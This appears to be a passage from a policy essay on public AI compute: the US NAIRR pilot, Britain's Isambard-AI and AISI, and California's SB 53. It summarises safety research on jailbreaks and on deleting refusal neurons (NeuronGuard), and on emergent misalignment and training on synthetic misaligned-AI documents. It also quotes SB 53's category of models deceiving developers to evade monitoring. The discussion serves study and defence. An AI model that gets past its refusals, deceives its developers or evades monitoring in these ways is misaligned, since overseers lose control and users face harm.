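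The date of the total matters because machines leave the pool. Oak Ridge retired Summit, which had a 16-bit peak above 3 exaflop/s, in November 2024. A total that still included it would greatly overstate what researchers can use today. Researchers also share most of the machines with people outside NAIRR. Argonne, for instance, awards time on its testbed through its own separate programme as well.

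### The safety priority and the first 35 projects

The theme of the first call was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", the phrase in the title of Biden's order. It gave five examples of research aims:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate, valid and reliable while controlling bias
- making trained models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
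- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs designed to make them fail
- improving assurance that models act in line with society's values and obey safety guarantees

Projects on healthcare, the environment or AI education could get computing time only as a second preference, but the aims were broad enough that many qualified anyway. Nearly everyone who builds a model wants it to be accurate and reliable.

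NSF and the Energy Department announced the first 35 projects on 6 May 2024. Twenty-seven received time on NSF-funded systems and eight on Energy Department systems. The projects described in the Energy Department's announcement include work on the safety and security of language models, privacy and synthetic data, as well as on permafrost, lakes, medical images and farm pests.

The table classifies eight of the 35 projects by main purpose, based on public descriptions. A project counts as safety research if its main purpose is to evaluate, understand, align or secure AI systems themselves. It counts as applied if its main purpose is a result in another field, including medicine, even when the team also wants its model to be fair or reliable. Everything else is "other".

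| Project | Host | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Lake-GPT, a model of water quality in lakes | Virginia Tech | Applied |
| Mapping permafrost from satellite images | University of Connecticut | Applied |
| Water movement on 2,000 mountain slopes | University of Connecticut | Applied |
| AI models that replace slow parts of scientific simulations | Florida International University | Applied |
| Monitoring patients in intensive care by video | Stanford | Applied |
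| Training shared models without sharing the data | Argonne | Other |
| Teaching robots from human feedback | Stanford | Other |
| Testing what compression does to language models | University of Utah | Safety |

The project descriptions come from Virginia Tech (2024), UConn Today's *AI Research on Arctic Permafrost Thaw Receives Support from NAIRR Pilot Program* (2024), the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*, Stanford HAI and the University of Utah. Five projects are applied research, one is safety research and two are in the category "other".

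Some of these classifications are debatable. The Utah group wanted to shrink language models to fit on a laptop or phone, which is not in itself a safety aim. The project counts as safety research here because NCSA reported that doctoral students used the computing time to evaluate the accuracy, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed models. The Stanford robot project involves using people's feedback to learn what they want, so it would count as alignment research under a broader definition. Also counting privacy as safety would add the Argonne project and bring the total to three of eight.

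Eight projects are too few to estimate the share for all 35, and they aren't a random sample. At least four of them used Energy Department machines, including Lake-GPT, which ran at Oak Ridge according to the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Alum Anuj Karpatne Featured at White House Event for AI Research*. Those four are half of the department's eight projects, and its laboratories mostly serve the natural sciences, so the true share of safety research was probably higher than one in eight. Still, a call devoted to safe and trustworthy AI clearly supported a good deal of environmental science.

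Safety was soon no longer the only top priority. Granted's copy of the call that opened in May 2024 includes developing open-source AI tools and training a workforce. A later call, which Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes for the university's researchers, gave priority to cancer treatment, agriculture, water and power grids, manufacturing and climate. Several of these had been second preferences in the first call, so safety, if it was still a priority, no longer ranked above them.

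It also remains one of NAIRR's four overall goals. NSF's 2025 wording is "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust", and the other three goals are faster discovery, a larger workforce and wider use of computing resources. Neither NSF nor the San Diego centre broke down the projects by subject when they announced their totals in 2026, so the totals don't show how much safety research the later rounds supported.

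### What one safety project did with its time

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, acknowledge two NAIRR awards, numbered 250513 and 260142. The numbers suggest that the awards date from 2025 and 2026, which would mean that safety projects still won time after the first call. (NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a separate service for studying the insides of large models.)

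Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals depend on a small share of a model's neurons, the units that pass signals from one layer to the next. An attacker can get around those neurons with a cleverly written prompt, called a jailbreak, or find and delete them if the model is open-weight. Gao and colleagues try to stop both attacks by spreading refusal over many more neurons during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

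Every 200 training steps, they show the model 750 harmful and 750 harmless requests. At each layer they fit a simple linear classifier that tells the two kinds apart from the activity of the neurons, and they mark the 5% of neurons with the largest weights. They then train the model on a safety loss with three parts:

L_safe = L_refuse + L_refuse without marked neurons + L_consistency

The first term penalises the model when it fails to refuse a harmful request in normal use. The second applies the same penalty with the marked neurons switched off. Those neurons can't learn while they are off, so other neurons have to take over their function, and the next round of classifiers marks the new ones. The consistency term keeps the model's outputs similar whether the marked neurons are on or off.

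The model must also learn its ordinary task, and the two sets of corrections often pull in opposite directions. When g₁ and g₂ conflict, where these are the corrections for the two goals in random order, the method replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

This removes only the part of g₁ that works against g₂. The random order keeps safety or the task from always giving way.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For models fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the table gives the share of harmful requests that still produced an unsafe answer after an attacker deleted safety neurons.

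| Model | No defence | Best earlier defence | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3 7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded 15 to 41% of the time against undefended models and at most 1% of the time against NeuronGuard. When the team marked the neurons only once, instead of finding them again during training, the success rate of the deletion attack on Llama rose from 4% to 29%. The defence usually lowered accuracy on the ordinary task by a few points. The largest drop was on school mathematics problems, where Qwen fell from 65% to 58%.

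The paper also offers a proof, which assumes that an attacker can exploit each of a layer's s safety neurons independently with probability α. The chance of exploiting at least one is then 1 − (1 − α)^s. If the defence puts a share ρ of the neurons out of reach, the exponent falls to (1 − ρ)s. With s = 50, α = 5% and ρ = 80%, the probability falls from 92% to 40%. But neurons in a trained network depend heavily on each other, so the assumption of independence is doubtful, and the result only lowers an upper bound on the attacker's success. The experiments are better evidence, but they include no attacks that retrain the model, which anyone with the weights can do.

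An acknowledgement shows that a team used an award, but not that the work would have failed without it. Gao and colleagues ran their experiments on two H100s. Renting two for a month at $1.80 an hour each would cost about $2,600, and many research groups could find that money elsewhere. The whole project could cost much more, because the results are averages over ten random seeds, which makes 120 combinations across three models and four tasks for NeuronGuard alone. Without the award, the team might have used a university cluster, tested fewer models or taken longer.

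Claims from applicants have a similar weakness. Joey Hejna, a doctoral student on the Stanford robot project, told Stanford HAI that the project "would not be possible" without NSF's GPU hours. He may well be right, since training robots on images takes a lot of computing, but he said this at the start of the project and had an incentive to praise the award.

A comparison with teams that narrowly missed out would be more convincing. NSF's director said in May 2024 that reviewers had judged 50 projects positively but that there weren't enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. That left about 15 positively reviewed projects without computing time in the first round. If most of them went ahead on other machines rather than stalling, the awards made less difference than the acknowledgements suggest.

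### The operations centre

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. Both Biden and Trump had supported it by then. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a lean operations capability for NAIRR, and NSF invited bids that September. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

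The centre will build a single national portal, support and train users, coordinate the agencies and companies that provide resources, and gradually take over work from the pilot. Under NSF's terms, the centre can't use the award to buy or run the main computing hardware, do its own research, or hold competitions to choose providers. NSF will review the centre after two years and may renew it for another five.

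Its budget is $35 million for up to five years, or about $7 million a year. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly reported $35 million "annually". NSF's invitation offered one award of up to $35 million for the full period, and Bruch gives the same sum over five years for the award NSF made, number 2616251. The money pays for staff and services, so the supply of chips still depends on other NSF grants, the Energy Department and gifts.

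NAIRR therefore has a more settled administration, but no statute establishes it. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would do so. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the bill with bipartisan support in March 2025, but it had not passed by that September, according to Tech Brew. The announcements of the operations centre a year later don't mention the bill. Any version that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Until a bill passes, NAIRR's funding depends on NSF's priorities and the yearly budget.

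NSF plans to connect the centre with three of its other programmes, which cover regional computing hubs, data infrastructure and improvements to existing datasets. AI Forge, a joint programme of NSF and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, isn't among them, and neither NSF nor Bruch mentions a link between it and NAIRR.

### Whether NAIRR subsidises the companies it should balance

Etchemendy said in 2024 that the pilot would "rebalance the AI ecosystem" in favour of researchers who want AI to serve the public. But many of the pilot's resources come from the companies whose influence it is meant to offset. A student who learns on one company's cloud will probably keep using it, so donated credits are also marketing. Sastry and colleagues' warning about cloud credits applies here too.

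Public money also supports these gifts. NSF paid the San Diego centre to provide technical support for NAIRR researchers on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, as Bruch reported in *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (2024). Nvidia supplied the platform, and taxpayers paid part of the cost of teaching people to use it. Public machines don't entirely avoid the problem either, since NSF paid for Nvidia chips when it upgraded Expanse.

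The case for accepting company donations is that the government gets a lot of computing for little money. It pays only for the staff who support the donated GPU-hours. Several of the donors compete with each other, which makes it harder for any one of them to lock in users. All of the first 35 projects ran on federally funded machines, so the program can work without company clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic have also contributed access to their closed models, which public chips could not replace.

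Donated resources address the cost of computing well, but they do less to reduce researchers' dependence on companies. Donors decide what to give and for how long, and the pilot warned applicants that resources might disappear from its catalogue as contributions ran out. Dependence is a particular problem for safety researchers, whose credit may come from the company that made the model they want to criticise. The duty to publish makes it hard for a donor to suppress finished results, but cautious teams may still avoid proposing projects that criticise a donor's model.

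Owning more machines would reduce the dependence, and it isn't clearly more expensive than renting. The H100s that NSF added to Expanse cost $5.3 million to buy. Renting the same number at $1.80 per GPU-hour would cost $2.1 million a year, so the purchase price equals about two and a half years' rent, excluding electricity and staff.

Researchers who use public machines depend on the government instead. Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research told Tech Brew that these researchers need safeguards against political interests as well as corporate ones. NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some for work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive. Less than a year earlier, the Energy Department had listed deepfake detection first among the problems the new NAIRR awards would help tackle.

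## The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource and AI Security Institute

No British law imposes duties on developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. The government relies on supercomputers that it funds for researchers to use, and on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models and funds safety research. Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models, including closed ones. AISI can also give outside researchers time on the country's largest public machine. In the United States, these roles are split between CAISI, which tests models, and NSF, which runs NAIRR.

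### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

The British counterpart of NAIRR is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its main machine, Isambard-AI, has its chips grouped into nodes of four, and each node has about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The government confirmed the funding in late 2023, and researchers began using the full machine in August 2025. Machines of this size usually take three to five years. Bristol saved time by installing the computer in a prefabricated data centre.

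The university advertises "over 21 exaflops of AI performance", which is four times the 16-bit peak of 5.4 exaflop/s used in the calculations above. Its figure is probably higher because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity.

The second machine is in Cambridge. In June 2026 it was Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. By November, the government's *AI Research Resource* named a newer machine, Zenith, and no longer mentioned Dawn. The chipmaker AMD had also joined the list of partners, so Zenith may well use AMD chips.

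In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. If the promise means twenty times Isambard-AI's present capacity, the government has to buy the equivalent of 19 more for about £53 million each, before paying for electricity and staff. The price of computing would have to fall to less than a quarter of what it was for Isambard-AI, which would take about four years if FLOP per dollar keeps doubling every two years. The plan is feasible only if the government buys most of the chips late in the decade or counts operations at a lower precision.

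An AIRR of that size would have a peak 16-bit performance of about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, slightly above the threshold at which the 2023 US executive order required owners to report a cluster. But if the government spreads the chips over several sites, no single training run is likely to use them all.

### Routes onto the machines

Researchers and companies get time through several routes, and the limits differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

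| Route | Main users | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing code | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams working on algorithms, tools and early products | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science call (closed December 2025) | Universities, public bodies, charities and companies | 200,000 and 1 million | Not given |
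| Open access call (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government backs | Up to 1 million | Not given |

Sovereign AI is a £500 million government fund that invests in British start-ups much as a venture capital firm would. Six companies won computing time in its first round, including one that makes a coding assistant and one that makes AI cheaper to run. Public research compute in Britain therefore also subsidises commercial AI development.

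The main calls for applications name priority fields, which changed within five months. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was open for one week from 30 June, and applicants answered 17 questions. The government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) followed in November.

| Call | Priority fields |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Fundamental AI research (especially "embodied" AI, such as robots), biosciences, materials, defence and national security |
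| November 2025 | Materials, fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies, AI-driven scientific discovery |
| Open access, 2026 | The same six as in November 2025 |

In June 2025, a team working on interpretability could have applied under fundamental AI research, and a team studying AI-assisted cyberattacks could have applied under national security. Both headings were gone by November. The closest heading in the 2026 call is AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools. A safety team could try to apply under that heading, but reviewers score how well a proposal matches the priorities, so a study of deceptive models would be at a disadvantage compared with one on fusion.

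*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended that schemes like AIRR and NAIRR support research that companies are likely to neglect. Its examples include the safety, security and robustness of high-compute models, neglected tropical diseases, and public health. AIRR's medical priority partly meets this recommendation, but the calls since November 2025 have left out safety.

The Gateway route is more open. In its description, the government names no priority fields for the route and invites universities to do fundamental research, test algorithms and run benchmarks. Safety researchers can therefore use this ordinary route, but for at most 10,000 GPU-hours. Some safety work has run on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol lists a project on how to train secure AI agents and how easy they are to corrupt, but it doesn't give the project's access route or size.

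### How the 2026 call chose its winners

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, checked whether applications to the open access call were eligible and then had each applicant review up to five rival proposals. Anyone who missed the reviewing deadline was disqualified. UKRI divided the reviewers into pools so that nobody's scores could affect their own ranking, then sorted the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals received GPU-hours first, with a partly random draw if there weren't enough for all of them. Any remaining hours could go to middle-tier proposals through another draw. Officials made the final decision and can pause any project if an urgent national need arises.

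This lottery could provide the evidence that is missing for NAIRR. When chance decides which of several similar proposals get computing time, any later difference between winners and losers is probably due to the award. UKRI would have to follow both groups, count their papers, models and software, and find out whether the losers got computing time elsewhere. Even then, the lottery would provide little evidence about safety research, because few safety projects are likely to have entered.

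### Why outcomes are hard to measure

An award of GPU-hours doesn't determine when a job runs. A program called a scheduler does that, and Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, describe the usual method. The scheduler gives every waiting job a score, roughly

priority = w₁ × waiting time + w₂ × fair share + w₃ × service level + w₄ × job size

and starts the job with the highest score that fits on the free chips. The fair-share term falls when a user has recently used a lot of time. Smaller jobs can fill gaps if they don't delay a job ahead of them. Administrators choose the weights w, so they also decide whether to favour small users over large ones or short waits over full machines.

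Users have to state in advance how long a job will take, and they ask for more time than they expect to need because many systems stop a job that overruns. This distorts the records, because computing centres usually charge for the time a user reserves (occupancy), not the time the chips spend doing useful work (utilisation). If a team reserves 64 chips for 24 hours and leaves them idle for half the time, the accounts show 1,536 GPU-hours of research, although the chips worked for 768. Zachariadis and colleagues propose that every British centre report utilisation divided by occupancy, which would be 50% in this example.

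A research team interviewed people at seven organisations between February and June 2026, including officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) responsible for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The officials wanted to know how to define and measure "productive use". A director at one facility said that scientific output was "poorly correlated" with the units in which centres award time. The team also ran a survey, but only ten people answered, most of them staff who run the machines or support users.

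Zachariadis and colleagues asked British centres for anonymised records of past jobs but got none on workable terms before the project ended, so they simulated scheduling with data from an American university cluster. In a test with heavy demand, jobs waited 113 minutes on average when the machine served them in order of arrival and 83 minutes under a tuned version of the formula above. A planner given every job in advance did no better on average waiting time, at 84 minutes, but was better at preventing long delays for short jobs. Tuning the existing software therefore seems to achieve most of the possible gain. These figures come from a single simulated workload, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen on Isambard-AI.

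Zachariadis and colleagues estimate that better records would cost £140,000 for a common data standard and £50,000 for the efficiency measure, together less than a thousandth of what Isambard-AI cost. But a project could get a perfect efficiency score by keeping its chips busy all day, even if the model it trained taught nobody anything. The study recommends pairing the efficiency measure with at least one measure of results, but nobody has agreed on what that should be for safety research. Counting papers would be easy, but a paper on a defence that developers adopt would count the same as a paper on one that everybody ignores.

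### A safety experiment that needed Isambard-AI

The clearest evidence that British public compute made safety work possible comes from Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded safety group. O'Brien, Young and colleagues write in the acknowledgements of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026) that the work was "made possible only" by AISI, which gave them access to Isambard-AI.

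The paper is about training data that teach good and bad habits together. A model that learns from such data can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. One known remedy is inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to misbehave in front of each bad example during training. The model learns to link the bad behaviour to the instruction, and it behaves better once the instruction is gone. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers could prepare a model earlier, during "midtraining", a stage between bulk pretraining and the final training of a chatbot. Their procedure had five steps:

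1. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. The token was the name of a "quarantine" mode and had no meaning for the model at first.
2. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave terribly in quarantine mode and normally outside it. They mixed in the same amount of ordinary pretraining data.
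3. They taught the model to chat with 200,000 ordinary conversations.
4. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. An instruction at the start of each conversation told the model that it was in quarantine mode.
5. They removed the token and tested how the model behaved.

In some versions of the fourth step, the bad advice was in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse, styles that stood for harmless traits a developer would want to keep. The tests included 280 new questions on the same three subjects, plus six broader evaluations of, for example, the model's stated goals and its answers to forbidden requests.

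| Model and instruction during the test | Dangerous advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary instruction | 49% | 41% |
| Midtraining, ordinary instruction | 21% | 17% |
| Midtraining, told it is in "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Midtraining, told it is in "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Midtraining, told it is in "quarantine" mode, in plain English | 51% | 37% |

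Midtraining more than halved both kinds of misbehaviour, and the writing styles still carried over. However, the plain word "quarantine" was enough to undo most of the benefit, even though none of the instructions in the last three rows contained the special token. Inoculation prompting, which is simpler, did better on dangerous advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

The method also depended heavily on its settings. It worked best with 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, and misbehaviour rose again when the team used 1.8 billion. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced the broader misbehaviour but had little effect on dangerous advice. The team had tuned the settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the weaker results on the other two may not be due to their size.

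Midtraining did better than inoculation prompting in one of the reinforcement-learning experiments, where the team rewarded the model for dangerous advice instead of showing it examples. When the midtraining documents covered all three kinds of bad behaviour, the protection held in every repeat, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the team also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting was again the better method.

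The paper is useful mainly because it shows the limits of an idea that other laboratories are pursuing. It cites 2026 work on alignment during midtraining from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company has less reason than an outside group to publish a method that mostly performs worse than a simpler one.

### How far to trust the acknowledgement

Each training run on the 120-billion-parameter model took about 690 GPU-hours (64 chips for 11 hours), which would cost about $1,240 at the $1.80 per GPU-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed. The seven main sets of documents and the nine-step test of data size required at least 16 runs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours and $20,000. The reinforcement learning and the other model sizes would add to this cost, but a philanthropic funder could probably have paid for at least the core experiment.

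Besides money, the work needed many chips with fast links between them. At two bytes per parameter, the 550-billion-parameter model takes up 1.1 terabytes before training starts, which is more than one Isambard-AI node can hold. O'Brien and colleagues also thank the Bristol staff for help with technical problems. One of the paper's authors works at AISI, so the acknowledgement is not independent evidence. It is still better evidence than NeuronGuard's acknowledgement of NAIRR, because O'Brien and colleagues state directly what would have happened without the machine, and the size of the models makes their claim believable.

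Geodesic's earlier work shows how quickly the need for compute can grow. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text contained about AI. Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

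| Training data | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference was smaller after chat training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The test is limited because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

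Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips and, by the formula C ≈ 6PD, used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. The ordinary model started from an existing checkpoint, so the four versions in the table required three new full runs, or 60,000 GPU-hours, which is six times the Gateway limit. A project of that size is large enough for the open access call, but the call does not list safety as a priority field. Until January 2026, such a project could have used the Innovator route, which covered new algorithms and took requests for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. Since then, medium-sized safety projects have had no obvious public route except AISI.

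Smaller studies are less affected. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) examines why models hallucinate, or present false answers as fact. The team fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mixtures of known and new facts. Models trained on more new facts gave more false answers about other things. The team then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found that adjusting certain individual features restored some of the lost knowledge. The project took over 100 fine-tuning runs, but models of this size fit easily on one Isambard-AI node, so a Gateway award could plausibly support a similar study.

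### How much time AISI has

Larger safety projects seem to depend on AISI, so it matters how much of Isambard-AI the institute controls. The government's overview of AIRR and its calls don't give a figure or explain how an outside group can ask AISI for time.

AISI's share can't be calculated by subtracting the known allocations either. Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if it ran without a break. The 2026 open access call offered 8 million, and Sovereign AI's first six companies could receive up to 6 million between them. Together these are less than a third of a year's capacity, and the rest has to cover other calls, repairs and idle time as well as AISI's use.

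Applying through AISI has advantages for safety researchers, because its staff can judge an alignment proposal better than a panel of materials scientists and can act without waiting for a call for applications. But without a published quota or procedure, groups that AISI doesn't already know may never find out that they can ask. A group that wanted to criticise AISI's tests would also have to ask AISI for computing time, much as NAIRR users may depend on credits from a company they study. The government could fix much of this by adding AI safety to the priority fields or by publishing how much time AISI can give away.

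### The Alignment Project

AISI also gives researchers money through the Alignment Project, an international fund that started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million after new partners joined, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, along with charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

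AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000.

The project can add cloud computing and credits for using companies' models to its funding, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. This combination answers economists' objection to public compute that researchers may need salaries or data more than chips. The three projects described in the institute's announcement have very different needs. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, which is mostly theory. A Stanford team wants to test a more predictable training method "at meaningful scale", which requires many GPU-hours. LawZero, a non-profit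 founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

So far AISI has published the projects' aims but no findings. The number of applications shows that many researchers are interested in alignment work, or at least in grants for it, but not whether the funding will make models safer. The announcement promised another round for the summer of 2026, but AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

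### Voluntary access or a duty to report

AISI tells job applicants that its staff have "priority access to top models". This lets them run their own tests on a model, as CAISI does. But a company can refuse access, delay it or limit it to some of its models without breaking any law. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff and written free evaluation software called Inspect, which O'Brien and colleagues used for their tests.

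A reporting duty would add the most information in areas where AISI learns least from access to models. Under a duty like the one in the 2023 US order, companies would have to tell officials about training runs they were still planning. Testing a model also can't reveal how well its developer guards the weights or whether an accident happened inside the company. A duty would also cover developers that don't cooperate, which may have the most to hide.

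Britain could also make better use of such reports than the United States did. If several developers reported the same weakness, AISI could describe it in general terms to an outside group and give that group time on Isambard-AI to study it in open-weight models.

One argument against a duty is that companies that now answer AISI's questions freely might refer everything to their lawyers and supply only what the law demands. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in 2024 while the compulsory reporting duty was in force, which is some evidence against this. However, the agreements and the duty were both new, and they overlapped for only months.

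Jurisdiction is a harder problem because most frontier developers are American and train their models abroad. A British law would probably have to apply to any company that offers its model in Britain. A developer that disliked the duty could delay releasing its models there, and the government may not want to risk that while it is trying to attract AI companies. Reports to Britain would also partly repeat what developers must already tell the EU and American states. These problems favour requiring only a few reports, perhaps notice of very large training runs, serious accidents and thefts of weights. Britain has less reason to demand the results of developers' own tests as long as AISI can run its own. That would change if a major developer stopped letting AISI test its models, and Parliament would then need months to pass a law that it could have prepared in advance.

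## California and New York: state laws and state clusters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) both imposes duties on frontier developers and sets out a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The duties on developers took effect on 1 January 2026, but CalCompute depends on money that legislators don't appear to have provided. New York has also passed a law on frontier developers and, separately, paid for a university cluster.

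### Who SB 53 covers

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the 2023 US order. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold. This method is closer to the European Commission's than to Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training.

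Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to the large ones. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore train a model far above the threshold and still have few duties.

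The thresholds are fixed, but by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. Ansari found the EU and US rules weak on this point. The department can only make recommendations, so a new threshold would need another law.

### What developers must publish and report

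| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments, in the same report | Large developers | The same | The public |
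| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

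The duties centre on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

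A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company chooses its own tests and limits, but once it publishes the framework, breaking it violates state law.

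The basic transparency report contains much less information. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law applies based on training compute, but it doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used.

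Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

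This bar is so high that if a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident. Only the fourth kind of incident covers anything like a near miss. Safety researchers would most like to hear about near misses, because they happen more often than disasters and come before them.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Training at the 10^26 threshold costs about $130 million at Heim and Koessler's hourly price and 40% utilisation, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 1% of that cost. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

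### What employees may disclose

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. The developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

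Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The protection is narrow. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger can rely only on the state's general whistleblower law. The new section also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so information from employees reaches the public only through officials. The attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

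### CalCompute, a plan without a budget

SB 53 doesn't build CalCompute. It creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design it: four from universities and national laboratories, four technical experts, three from labour organisations, and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The consortium has to send a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve. The report must cover seven topics:

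- the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and running CalCompute, and where the money could come from
- its governance and operation
- who may use it, and how to choose projects
- the state's technology workforce and fair routes into it
- any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with outside organisations
- how the project can give priority to existing public-sector workers

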